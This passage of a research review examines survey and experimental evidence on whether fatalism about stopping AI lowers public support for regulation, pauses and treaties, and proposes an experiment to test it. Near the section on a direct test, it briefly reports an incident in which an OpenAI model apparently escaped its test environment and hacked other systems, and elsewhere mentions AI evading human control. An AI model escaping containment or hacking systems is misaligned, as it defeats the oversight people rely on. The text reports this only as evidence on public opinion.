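The AI Policy Institute came closer to a fair comparison in June 2026, when it asked likely voters to choose between pairs of approaches (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", users alone would be responsible for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks, such as AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe, so it is a pause in the sense used here.

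| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |
| Safety rules or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |

People may prefer rules to a ban because they think nobody can halt AI but rules could make it less harmful. They may also think a ban would give China the lead, or that AI is too useful to give up. The 66% may include people with each of these views, but the institute did not ask for their reasons.

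The choice between a ban and no regulation is more informative. Someone who thinks a halt is impossible has little practical reason to choose a ban, and might be expected to pick no regulation or say "not sure". Only 37% of voters did either. The other 63% chose the ban, so they must either think it could achieve something or have another reason, such as anger at AI companies.

The AI Policy Institute interprets much of the support for a ban as a refusal to leave AI unregulated. The figures fit this interpretation, since 63% chose a ban over no regulation but only 21% chose one over rules. At least two thirds of those who preferred a ban to no regulation therefore did not choose it when rules were available. But this makes the 63% weaker evidence against fatalism, because a fatalist could also choose a ban in protest.

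Support for a ban over no regulation has grown. In January 2025, the institute asked a similar question, and 48% chose a ban and 18% no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026, 63% chose a ban and 17% no regulation, so the share choosing neither had fallen by 14 points. If people had been giving up on the idea of stopping AI, we would expect that share to rise, though the earlier poll sampled Americans in general and the later one likely voters.

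The China argument might explain why Republicans are less keen than Democrats on a ban. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, compared with 34% on the Democratic side. In the institute's June poll, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats preferred rules to no regulation, a gap of only five points, but 56% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats preferred a ban to no regulation, a gap of 17. We would expect this pattern if wanting to stay ahead reduced support for a ban but not for rules.

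In January 2025, however, 48% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats chose a ban. Support then rose by 26 points among Democrats and by 8 among Republicans. Republicans were probably already worried about China in January, so partisan reactions to President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, may explain more of the gap.

Age differences also give some reason to doubt that wanting to win the race reduces support for regulation. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Yet in a Fox News poll (2026), voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to call federal action on AI regulation urgent (84% compared with 69%). Age groups differ in many other ways, including how worried they are about AI, so this doesn't show that caring about leadership has no effect.

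Support for a pause varies so much with the poll question that a single comparison with safety rules means little. The AI Policy Institute found 21% support for a temporary ban when the alternative was rules, but 82% agreed that companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Quinnipiac's 30% for a pause and the 64% in the Future of Life Institute survey fall in between. A respondent could consistently reject a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI and still want to hold back AI smarter than humans. The low figures from Quinnipiac and the AI Policy Institute don't show how many people think a halt is impossible, because both polls also offered a popular, milder policy.

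The institute also asked about a halt that a community could carry out by itself. When the choice was between banning new data centres locally and allowing them with AI safeguards, 38% chose the ban and 47% the safeguards. The local ban did much better against regulation than the national ban on more powerful AI did. This may be because a town can keep out a data centre without China's cooperation, so the ban looks more likely to work. People may also object to a nearby data centre for practical reasons unrelated to controlling AI.

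### Acting with other countries

Americans are more divided on whether to regulate AI with other countries than on whether to regulate it at all. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51% said the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation and 49% said it should act independently, which is effectively a tie given the three-point margin of error. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and a similar share of Republicans favoured independence.

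The 49% may still support regulation. In the same poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, so at least 26% (49 + 77 − 100) thought it urgent and wanted America to act independently. Some may think other governments would cheat, and some may not want foreigners to influence American law. Others may think America can regulate AI well on its own, which is the opposite of fatalism.

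The AI Policy Institute found more support for cooperation in June. When it asked voters about working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, 55% were in favour, 26% were against and 19% were not sure. The question included opponents' fear that such agreements would slow America down while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions".

The result is hard to apply to a treaty that includes China, because the question gave coordination with allies as a benefit and described China as unrestrained. Someone who would support a treaty only if China joined therefore had good reason to answer no. The China argument might raise support for a treaty that binds China and lower support for one among allies, but neither Fox News nor the institute asked about the two separately.

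In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, half of voters wanted America to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements. Another 23% preferred building powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. But the first option assumed that America could impose its terms on other countries, which a treaty can't guarantee.

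### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Researchers use conjoint experiments to find out which parts of a policy people like, something polls that describe the whole policy at once can't show. They show people pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random and ask which one they prefer. This randomization lets them estimate the effect of each feature by comparing how often people choose policies with it to how often they choose policies without it.

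Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation. Governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents had read that international rules would be "agreed internationally by many countries", which is close to a treaty, but none of the proposals was a pause.

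Aiming for safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Making the rules international instead of national raised it by 2.9 points, and having them come from governments instead of firms raised it by the same amount. By these estimates, people would choose an international safety proposal from governments about 59% of the time, and a national innovation proposal from technology firms about 41% of the time.

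| Country | Effect of safety instead of innovation (percentage points) | Effect of international instead of national rules (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3 (not significant) | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |

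People preferred international rules everywhere except in the two leading AI powers, the US and China. Brazilians and South Africans may reason like the voter in Iceland, who thought only the US and China could halt AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest instead that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position, since Americans and Chinese have more to lose by sharing control. Both explanations fit the data, and the experiment can't distinguish between them because it varied the proposals but not people's beliefs about them.

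The American average of nearly zero may also combine opposite reactions from two groups. If half of Americans were ten points more likely to choose a proposal because it was international and the other half ten points less likely, the average would be zero. The partisan split in the Fox News poll makes something like this plausible.

Across the seven countries, international rules were most popular for warfare, where their effect was 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. We might expect the opposite if most people thought rivals would break agreements, because cheating would be most dangerous in warfare. But support for international rules on warfare was weakest in the United States and China, whose governments would matter most to an AI arms treaty. Americans showed no clear preference on warfare either, and Chinese respondents strongly preferred national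 rules for it.

The survey question closest to fatalism was about how predictable AI's consequences are for society. People who found them less predictable preferred safety over innovation more strongly, but were very slightly less likely to agree that AI requires regulation (r = −0.07). This may be because people who can't foresee what AI will do doubt that a law could control it. However, a person can find AI unpredictable and still think that governments could stop it. Careless answers could also produce such a small correlation, because "very predictable" and "strongly agree" were both at the high end of their scales and about 39% of respondents failed the survey's attention check.

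## Experiments on AI risk messages, and a design that would isolate fatalism

Surveys cannot easily show whether fatalism lowers support for regulation, because fatalists may also differ from other people in how much they dread AI or trust their government. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages. The groups are then alike apart from chance differences, so a gap in support too large to be chance must come from the messages. Researchers have run several such experiments on AI risk. Most varied how frightening the messages made AI look, and few varied whether the messages suggested that anyone could do something about it.

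### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

The experiment most relevant to fatalism comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. In it, 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to read one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles described AI as advancing rapidly and capable of causing a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by escaping human control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce them, while the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported the emotions they felt while reading and answered questions about risk and policy.

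The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating (7), compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible, which may have limited its effect.

The policy questions followed the wording of Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls. One asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support for the agency was significantly higher in all three article groups than in the control group. Average support was highest among people who read the hope article, but the three article groups did not differ significantly. The author attributes the hope article's higher average at least partly to its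 credibility and to readers' belief that regulation would be effective. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to explain it. People who felt more afraid also supported the agency more.

The other question was about a six-month pause on some AI development, and followed a short overview of opinions on the idea. The fear article had the strongest effect on responses to this question. Fear was associated with more support for a pause, and hope with less.

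These results count against the claim that doom messages reduce support for regulation. Readers of the fear article learned about a possible catastrophe and nothing about how to avert it, and their support for both policies rose. According to the extended parallel process model, such readers judge efficacy from what they already believe. Perhaps most of them already thought regulation could work, or perhaps fear raises support whatever people think of the remedy. Support could also have fallen among a fatalistic minority without showing up in the average. The author mentions that Republicans saw more risk from AI yet supported regulation less, so a group can see more danger without wanting more rules.

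But none of the three articles told readers that nothing could be done. The fear article left out the remedy but did not cast doubt on it, which a fatalistic message would do.

The hope article isn't a clean opposite of fatalism either, because it probably changed two beliefs at once. Good news about safety work can make a regulator look more effective, but it can also make disaster look less likely even without new policy. Suppose a reader first thinks the chance of disaster is 30% with no new policy, 25% with an agency and 15% with a pause. After reading the hope article, she puts them at 25%, 15% and 15%. In her view, the agency now removes ten percentage points of risk instead of five, and the pause removes ten instead of fifteen, so she has more reason to support the agency and less reason to support the pause. This would explain why hope seemed to raise support for the agency and lower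 support for the pause, though the author did not test it.

The author asks readers to treat the findings with caution. This was her first study of the kind, and she had one summer for it. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analysis. She finds it hard to draw firm recommendations from this study alone, and suggests that someone validate the results and measure people's opinions before and after they read.

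### Why the mediation analysis does not show that efficacy caused the support

The finding about perceived efficacy is the most relevant to fatalism, and it relies on mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of a message's effect on support comes from changing a particular belief. Researchers estimate how much the message changes the belief, and how much support differs between people who read the same message but differ in the belief. They then multiply the two estimates.

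Random assignment justifies only the first of these estimates. The author randomly assigned who read the hope article, but not who believed that regulation works. People who believe it may differ in many ways from others who read the same article, and those differences can reintroduce the confounding that random assignment is meant to remove.

Suppose that trust in government has a correlation of 0.6 with believing that regulation works and 0.5 with supporting it, and that the belief has no effect on support. People who score one standard deviation higher on the belief will still be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations more supportive on average, only because they tend to be more trusting. If the hope article raises the belief by 0.4 standard deviations, mediation analysis will estimate that the change in belief raised support by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, when the true effect is zero. The estimate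 would be the same 0.12 even if the article had no effect on support at all, offset by a spurious effect of −0.12 through some other route.

Support for the agency may also raise perceived efficacy, rather than the other way around. People who have just said they want an AI agency are likely to say, a few questions later, that it would work. The three articles also did not differ significantly in their effect on support for the agency, so the hope article's higher average may be due to chance. If so, there is no advantage for perceived efficacy to explain.

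A separate problem is that the study used only one article for each emotion, and the hope and fear articles also differed in their facts, their credibility and how much danger they conveyed. When a commenter raised this, the author agreed and said this was why she had measured emotions. Those measurements help show whether the articles aroused the intended feelings, but they can't separate the effect of feeling hopeful from the effect of learning that safety work is going well.

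Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. Any article has quirks, such as a memorable example or a clumsy sentence, that make it a little more or less persuasive. If these quirks typically shift support by 0.1 standard deviations, two articles will typically differ by about 0.14 for reasons unrelated to fear or hope, however many people read them. Using eight articles in each condition would reduce that difference between conditions to about 0.05.

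*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Stories about identifiable victims raised concern about AI more than statistical ones did. The researchers used a mediation analysis to attribute the difference to the stories' vividness. This evidence has the same weakness as other mediation analyses, because the researchers could not randomly assign how vivid a reader found a story.

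### What doomsday headlines do to concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report a much larger set of experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The three studies had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups saw five headlines with opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

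The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. The increase on a ten-point scale in the third study was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

The existential headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of these harms' impact by 0.42 points out of ten, but this drop was just short of significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third study. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

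Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policy but not fatalism. Their 19 outcomes include the perceived power of AI, but a person can think AI very powerful and still expect governments to control it. In the first study, they asked about a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second they added support for AI governance and policies. However, they tested only the distraction hypothesis, and the article's main text includes estimates for concern but not for policy. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the doomsday headlines changed support for governance. If the second study's four groups were equal in size, each had about 750 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.14 standard deviations.

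Even a clear answer would concern fear and not fatalism, because the headlines varied how dangerous AI looked.

### The closest anyone has come to varying fatalism

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have told some people that dangerous AI is unstoppable and others that it can be stopped, and then compared their support for regulation. Researchers have varied nearby things instead:

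- Tone. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's environmental effects to 2,142 Americans as either positive or negative. Positive messages lowered support for regulation.
- Timing. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a study by Menon and Zhang of how forecasts about when AI will arrive affect people's attitudes. That is closer to expectation of development than to fatalism.
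- Mobilisation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, are concerned with what moves people to political action.

Another experiment, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, ran in June 2026 and included an index of support for AI-specific regulation. Participants watched one of three videos, whose content is hidden in the public register. The experiment seems to be mainly about AI's economic effects, since its other outcomes include expectations about jobs and views on redistribution.

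An older experiment included a condition called "AI fatalism". Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt AI for hiring or lending. Between two such cases, a third read an essay arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, a third read one arguing that biased algorithms may still be fairer than biased people, and the rest read nothing. The fatalistic essay lowered managers' recommendations to adopt AI by 0.28 standard deviations and made them think lawsuits were more likely.

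This result doesn't show that fatalism makes people more willing to restrict AI, because the managers could decline to use the technology, and a fatalist about dangerous AI thinks nobody can do that. People who think AI can't be made safe have a reason to want a ban if it would work, but those who also think AI can't be stopped have a reason to think it wouldn't.

The essay may not have made the managers fatalistic about bias either. Cowgill and colleagues asked them to reconsider each case after an imaginary six months of engineering work. Managers who had read the fatalistic essay did not expect less from this work than other managers did, and by some estimates they expected slightly more. Fear of lawsuits is a likelier explanation for the essay's effect than a belief that bias was incurable, though readers would naturally assume the latter without that question.

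The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, advises campaigners in its *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) to distinguish AI from human thinking, which it says "reduces fatalism and fear". In the focus groups and interviews reported in its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), people who had described AI as an outside force taking over society began to describe it as something humans can control after reading that it isn't conscious.

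That is a change in something close to fatalism, but the focus groups had only 36 participants, and neither they nor the interviews had a comparison group. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI Methods Supplement* (2026) also describes randomised surveys that the institute ran with 7,867 adults in 2022 and 2023. These tested messages about AI and bias, and measured support for policies to prevent harm. In one survey, some people read a definition of AI and others read the same definition with an added clause about AI's lack of consciousness. Changing one clause is a good way to avoid the Oxford study's problem with content. But if the clause reduces fear as well as fatalism, as the toolkit claims, its effect on policy support would reflect both changes. People might feel more able to control AI but also see less need to control it.

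### A direct test

A test of fatalism has to change whether people think action can work while keeping the danger the same. *Hope in the Depths of Despair*, a health experiment, presented its information in a suitable order. Participants first read about the threat from HPV, a virus that causes genital warts, and then about how well vaccination works.

In an AI version, all participants would read the same account of the danger, preferably one based on a real event. If they dismissed the threat, the test would be useless, because according to fear-appeal theory, fatalism should matter most among people who take the danger seriously. Engagious, a consultancy, reports in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that its focus groups found catastrophe far more plausible after hearing about the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test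 environment and hacked other systems. However, the groups were small and Engagious did not assign the messages at random.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of three endings. One group would read something like "Nobody can prevent this. If one country bans these systems, others will build them, and no test will catch the dangerous ones." A second group would read "People can prevent this. The leading countries can halt these systems together, and tests can catch the dangerous ones." The third group would read nothing more. Without the third group, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in support between the first two came from hopelessness lowering it or reassurance raising it, and campaigners worried about doom messages need to know this.

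The fatalistic ending needs to say both that AI development is unstoppable and that its bias or danger is incurable. US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 provide a real example of the first claim made alone. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), industry witnesses often treated AI as inevitable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that attempts to pause it were unfeasible. Someone can accept that argument and still think that testing rules would make AI safer. If participants read only the second claim, they may respond like Cowgill and colleagues' managers and turn against the technology.

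The endings should also come in several versions that use different examples and experts, and each hopeful version should match a hopeless one almost word for word. Since nobody knows which ending is true, the researchers could attribute both to real experts who disagree, and explain the disagreement to participants afterwards.

#### Checking what the messages changed

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether a message changed the belief it was meant to change. Here, the researchers could ask participants whether governments could prevent dangerous AI if they tried as hard as they could. They should also ask participants to estimate the chance of serious harm without new laws (p in the formula for supporting a law) and with the strongest laws they can imagine (q). The hopeless ending should bring q close to p without changing p.

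This may be difficult in practice, because a danger sounds more likely to happen when nobody can prevent it, even if it is described in the same words. If the hopeless ending also raises p, the extra fear could increase support and hide the effect of fatalism. The researchers should therefore test the wording on a separate sample and revise it until the ending barely changes p. They should also check whether readers expect the AI to be built, since people who read that AI can be stopped may conclude that nobody will build it.

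The order of the questions also matters. People who have just said that nothing can prevent dangerous AI may feel obliged to reject a law to be consistent. Asking about policy first avoids this, but people may then adjust their stated beliefs to fit the policies they chose. The researchers could randomize the order and test whether it affects the answers. They should not drop participants whose beliefs did not change. The people convinced by a hopeless message probably differ from those convinced by a hopeful one, so dropping everyone else would undo the random assignment.

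#### Asking about each policy separately

Support for testing rules, for a pause and for a treaty should be measured separately, because an average would hide the differences that would explain why support changed. If the hopeless ending lowers support for a pause and a treaty but not for testing rules, people probably want testing rules for their other benefits. If support for all three holds steady even though fatalism clearly rose, expressive support becomes more plausible.

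The treaty question should specify that China is bound by the same terms. Engagious found that some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America regulated its own companies, yet most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They could answer a question about "international cooperation" either way. Engagious also found conservatives more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation", which is another reason to name the measures. Some liberals in the groups doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently, so each question should state whether respondents should assume the rules would be enforced.

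A fourth outcome, support for compensating people AI has injured, would help show whether fatalism caused any drop in support, since fatalists have no special reason to oppose compensation. If the hopeless ending lowers support for compensation as much as support for a pause, it has probably just put people in a bad mood or made them tired of the subject.

### How many people the test would need

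The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

Here d is the difference in average support, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For d = 0.1, the formula gives 1,570 people per group when the constants are not rounded to two decimal places.

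A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small but politically meaningful. If 70% of people support a policy, it corresponds to between four and five percentage points. There is also reason to expect effects of about this size on a familiar issue. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers used AI to write personalised simulations of two long-term risks. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, the simulations shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.67 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.10, which was not significant. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and people's views on it were more closely tied to ideology. AI regulation is now constantly in the news, so people's opinions of it are probably hard to move as well.

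The Oxford study had about 300 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations but only a 23% chance of detecting one of 0.1. The lack of a significant difference among the three articles is therefore weak evidence that they worked equally well. The hope article could easily have been more effective than the fear article by 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

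#### Showing that there is no meaningful effect

An ordinary significance test can't establish that fatalism makes no difference to support, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference. The researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, they set a margin, the largest difference they would regard as negligible, so that they can't choose one that gives the answer they want. They conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference falls entirely within that margin.

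If fatalism has no effect, a study needs 1,713 people per group for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within a margin of 0.1 in either direction. Suppose a study of that size finds that the hopeless ending lowers average support by 0.03. The interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.03, so the researchers can rule out a meaningful effect. If the drop is 0.06, the interval extends to about −0.12, and they can't rule one out. That drop isn't significant in an ordinary test either, so the result is inconclusive. With 300 people per group, the interval would extend 0.13 on each side, so the study could not demonstrate equivalence even if the two averages were identical.

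| Aim (80% power) | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations | 393 |
| Detect a difference of 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Show that any difference is smaller than 0.1, if there is none | 1,713 |
| Detect a difference of 0.1 in each of three policies, with a correction for testing three times | 2,094 |
| Detect a difference of 0.05 | 6,280 |

Three groups of 1,713 come to 5,139 people, less than half the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers would need fewer people if they also asked about policy support some weeks before the experiment. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.6, which is typical of the repeated AI questions in the Annenberg surveys, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the 1,570 people needed per group to about 1,005. Testing whether fatalism matters more to frightened people, as the extended parallel process model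 implies, requires many more people. If half the participants are highly concerned about AI and half are not, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects in the two halves takes about 6,280 people per group.

All of these figures depend on how much a short text can change people's fatalism. Suppose that each standard deviation of fatalism lowers support by 0.2. An ending that raises fatalism by half a standard deviation will then lower support by 0.1, and the study will need 1,570 people per group. If the ending raises fatalism by only a quarter of a standard deviation, support will fall by 0.05 and the study will need four times as many people. The interpretation of the equivalence margin also depends on how much the text changes fatalism. If a text raises fatalism by a quarter of a standard deviation and the study shows that support fell by less than 0.1, a full standard deviation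 of fatalism might still lower support by almost 0.4.

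## Evidence from climate change, nuclear war and privacy

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied how fatalism about other dangers relates to what people want done about them. Most of the data concern climate change. Nuclear war and online privacy are useful comparisons because many people felt powerless over both and still wanted governments to act. In the most direct experiment, run in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, two psychologists tried to make people fatalistic about the virus and then asked whether they supported efforts to contain it.

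### Climate fatalism in 48 countries

Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, analysed two international surveys with more than 50,000 respondents in 48 countries. They defined climate fatalism as the belief that climate change is unstoppable and that one has no power over it. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to report having changed their behaviour and being willing to pay to address the problem. Fatalists were less likely to report either. Fatalism also altered the link between perceived danger and these responses, so threat and efficacy seem to interact, as fear-appeal theory predicts.

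Neither outcome is quite the same as policy support, because both cost the respondent something. A fatalist expects no extra safety from a climate measure, so she has little reason to pay for it herself, but she might still favour a law whose costs fall on oil companies. A comparable question about AI would be whether people would pay more tax to fund inspections of AI companies, which is much more demanding than asking whether AI requires regulation.

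The surveys are also correlational. People who don't want to pay have a motive to say that paying is pointless, so their unwillingness could cause their fatalism.

### Doubting that people can act and doubting that they will

Two American surveys from 2013 are more relevant to policy support. In April, researchers asked 674 people who thought global warming was happening what made them doubt that it could be reduced. A quarter of the answers were that people don't care enough or won't change, 18% were about greed or money, 10% were about politicians and 6% were about other countries. Another 10% were that the outcome is up to nature or God, and only 6% were that it was too late. Most doubters therefore thought people could reduce global warming but expected them not to.

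In December, the researchers turned these answers into statements and asked 1,310 people to rate them, leaving out anyone who was very sure that global warming was not happening. One group of statements, such as "Most people are unwilling to take individual action", measured what the researchers called constructive doubt, and another, such as "It's already too late to do anything about global warming", measured fatalistic doubt. Respondents also gave their views on six policies, including regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, and said how likely they would be to take 14 political actions, such as writing to officials, if someone they respected asked them to.

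| Belief | Correlation with policy support | Coefficient for policy support | Correlation with political intentions | Coefficient for political intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People won't do enough (constructive doubt) | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| People can't do anything (fatalistic doubt) | −0.40 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| One person's actions make a difference | +0.26 | +0.07 | +0.31 | +0.13 |

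The coefficients are adjusted for the other beliefs in the table and two kinds of hope. People who thought others wouldn't act were more supportive of climate policy, while people who thought nobody could do anything were less supportive. A poll that asked only whether people were "pessimistic about solving climate change" would have combined these two groups and might have found no link between pessimism and policy support.

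Fatalistic doubt was about as closely linked to policy support as to political intentions, which counts against the idea that fatalism discourages political action without affecting policy preferences. The link to policy support was moderate. Support averaged 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 4 and was about 0.15 points lower for each standard deviation increase in fatalistic doubt. Someone two standard deviations more fatalistic than average, but otherwise typical, would score about 2.55, just above the midpoint.

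The belief that one person's actions make no difference had a weaker link to policy support than to political intentions, as Sutton's theory implies. However, a single question measured this belief, and both coefficients are small.

The main weakness of the survey is its scale for fatalistic doubt, which also included a slightly longer version of the statement "Humans can't affect global warming because you can't fight Mother Nature". People who think the warming is natural would agree with that. They would also oppose limits on carbon dioxide, but because they don't think it causes the problem rather than out of fatalism. Fatalistic doubt correlated at 0.64 with agreeing that nobody needs to worry because nature, or science and technology, will take care of the problem. Many of the survey's "fatalists" therefore saw little danger. In the AI debate, their counterparts are people who dismiss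 the risk, whereas most of the public is worried about AI.

The regression also left out political ideology. In the April survey, conservatives were more likely than liberals to mention nature or God and to think it was too late. Conservatives tend to oppose climate regulation for other reasons, such as cost, so political ideology probably accounts for some of the −0.23.

### Separating "too late" from worry and denial

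Newer surveys show that few people think it is too late to act on climate change, though many feel bad about it. In autumn 2023, 13% of Americans agreed that it was already too late to do anything about global warming, while 60% disagreed, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a long-running survey series by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. Far more, 47%, agreed that a single individual's actions wouldn't make any difference.

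*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found that in November 2025, 64% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, and 40% said they felt hopeless when they thought about it. If the share who think it is too late was still about 13%, at least 27% of adults felt hopeless without believing this. Asking people whether they feel hopeless is therefore a poor way to measure fatalism. An AI poll that counted people who feel "overwhelmed" as fatalists would have the same problem.

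Surveys can also separate fatalism from denial. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorted people aged 50 and over in England into five groups by their answers to statements about climate risk. A "risk-aware but fatalistic" group made up 11.1%, and a group that dismissed the risk made up 5.8%. Comparing policy support between the fatalistic group and people who are equally aware of the risk but not fatalistic would avoid the main problem with the 2013 survey.

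Canadians greatly overestimate how common climate fatalism is. In *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, Ross surveyed 1,431 people in August and September 2025 and found that 11% to 12% thought climate action no longer mattered, but respondents guessed on average that 42% did. This matters for collective efficacy because a person who thinks two fifths of the country has given up may decide that a campaign can't succeed, even if she believes the policy would work. Ross also asked about a widely reported interview in which the environmentalist David Suzuki declared the fight against climate change lost. About 18% recalled the headline, and their most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Ross calls for research into whether this fatalism affects climate action.

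Despair evidently doesn't stop everyone from acting, and taking part can reduce it. The commentary *I have no future* argues that doomism is dangerous because it produces despair, which undermines action. But when researchers interviewed participants in a climate march, a common response was that they had no hope and were marching out of duty. Others had become hopeful only when they arrived and saw the crowd.

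Different unpleasant emotions may also have different effects. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* describes a study of 418 people in Britain in which those who felt fearful were more likely to back climate policies and those who felt dread were less likely to. The researchers measured how people felt at that moment, not how they felt about the climate. They also did not measure whether people thought anything could be done, so the study does not show that dread is fear without hope.

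### Climate messages of hope and gloom

Experiments on climate messages give less clear results than the surveys. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) found that an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions made Americans less motivated to act than a pessimistic one did. It also made them less distressed and made climate change seem less of a risk. People who hear that a problem is being solved may decide that it needs less of their attention, as may have happened with the hopeful article in the Oxford study of AI messages. The pessimistic message reported slow progress, which doesn't imply that progress is impossible, so the result isn't evidence that fatalism is harmless.

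Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, made a better comparison. Some participants read only about the harm climate change does, while others read that political action against it could work, that politicians would respond, or that people like them could take part. These messages correspond fairly closely to response efficacy and self-efficacy. But Feldman and Hart traced the messages' influence on political participation through hope, fear and anger, which they could not randomly assign.

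The largest experiment tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared each with a control group that read a passage of literature. One condition was meant to arouse negative emotions. It had quite different effects on the four outcomes:

- People were 12.1 percentage points more willing to share climate information on social media, the largest gain of any condition.
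- Average support for climate policies did not fall. It did fall among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the average participant was at about 86.
- People completed fewer pages of a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted.
- Belief in climate change did not rise as much as it did in the best condition, which made the problem feel closer and raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100.

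In the study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, gloomy messages increased social media sharing but reduced tree planting. However, the conditions that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience. Some negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time spent, but people who take longer over a text may also differ in other ways.

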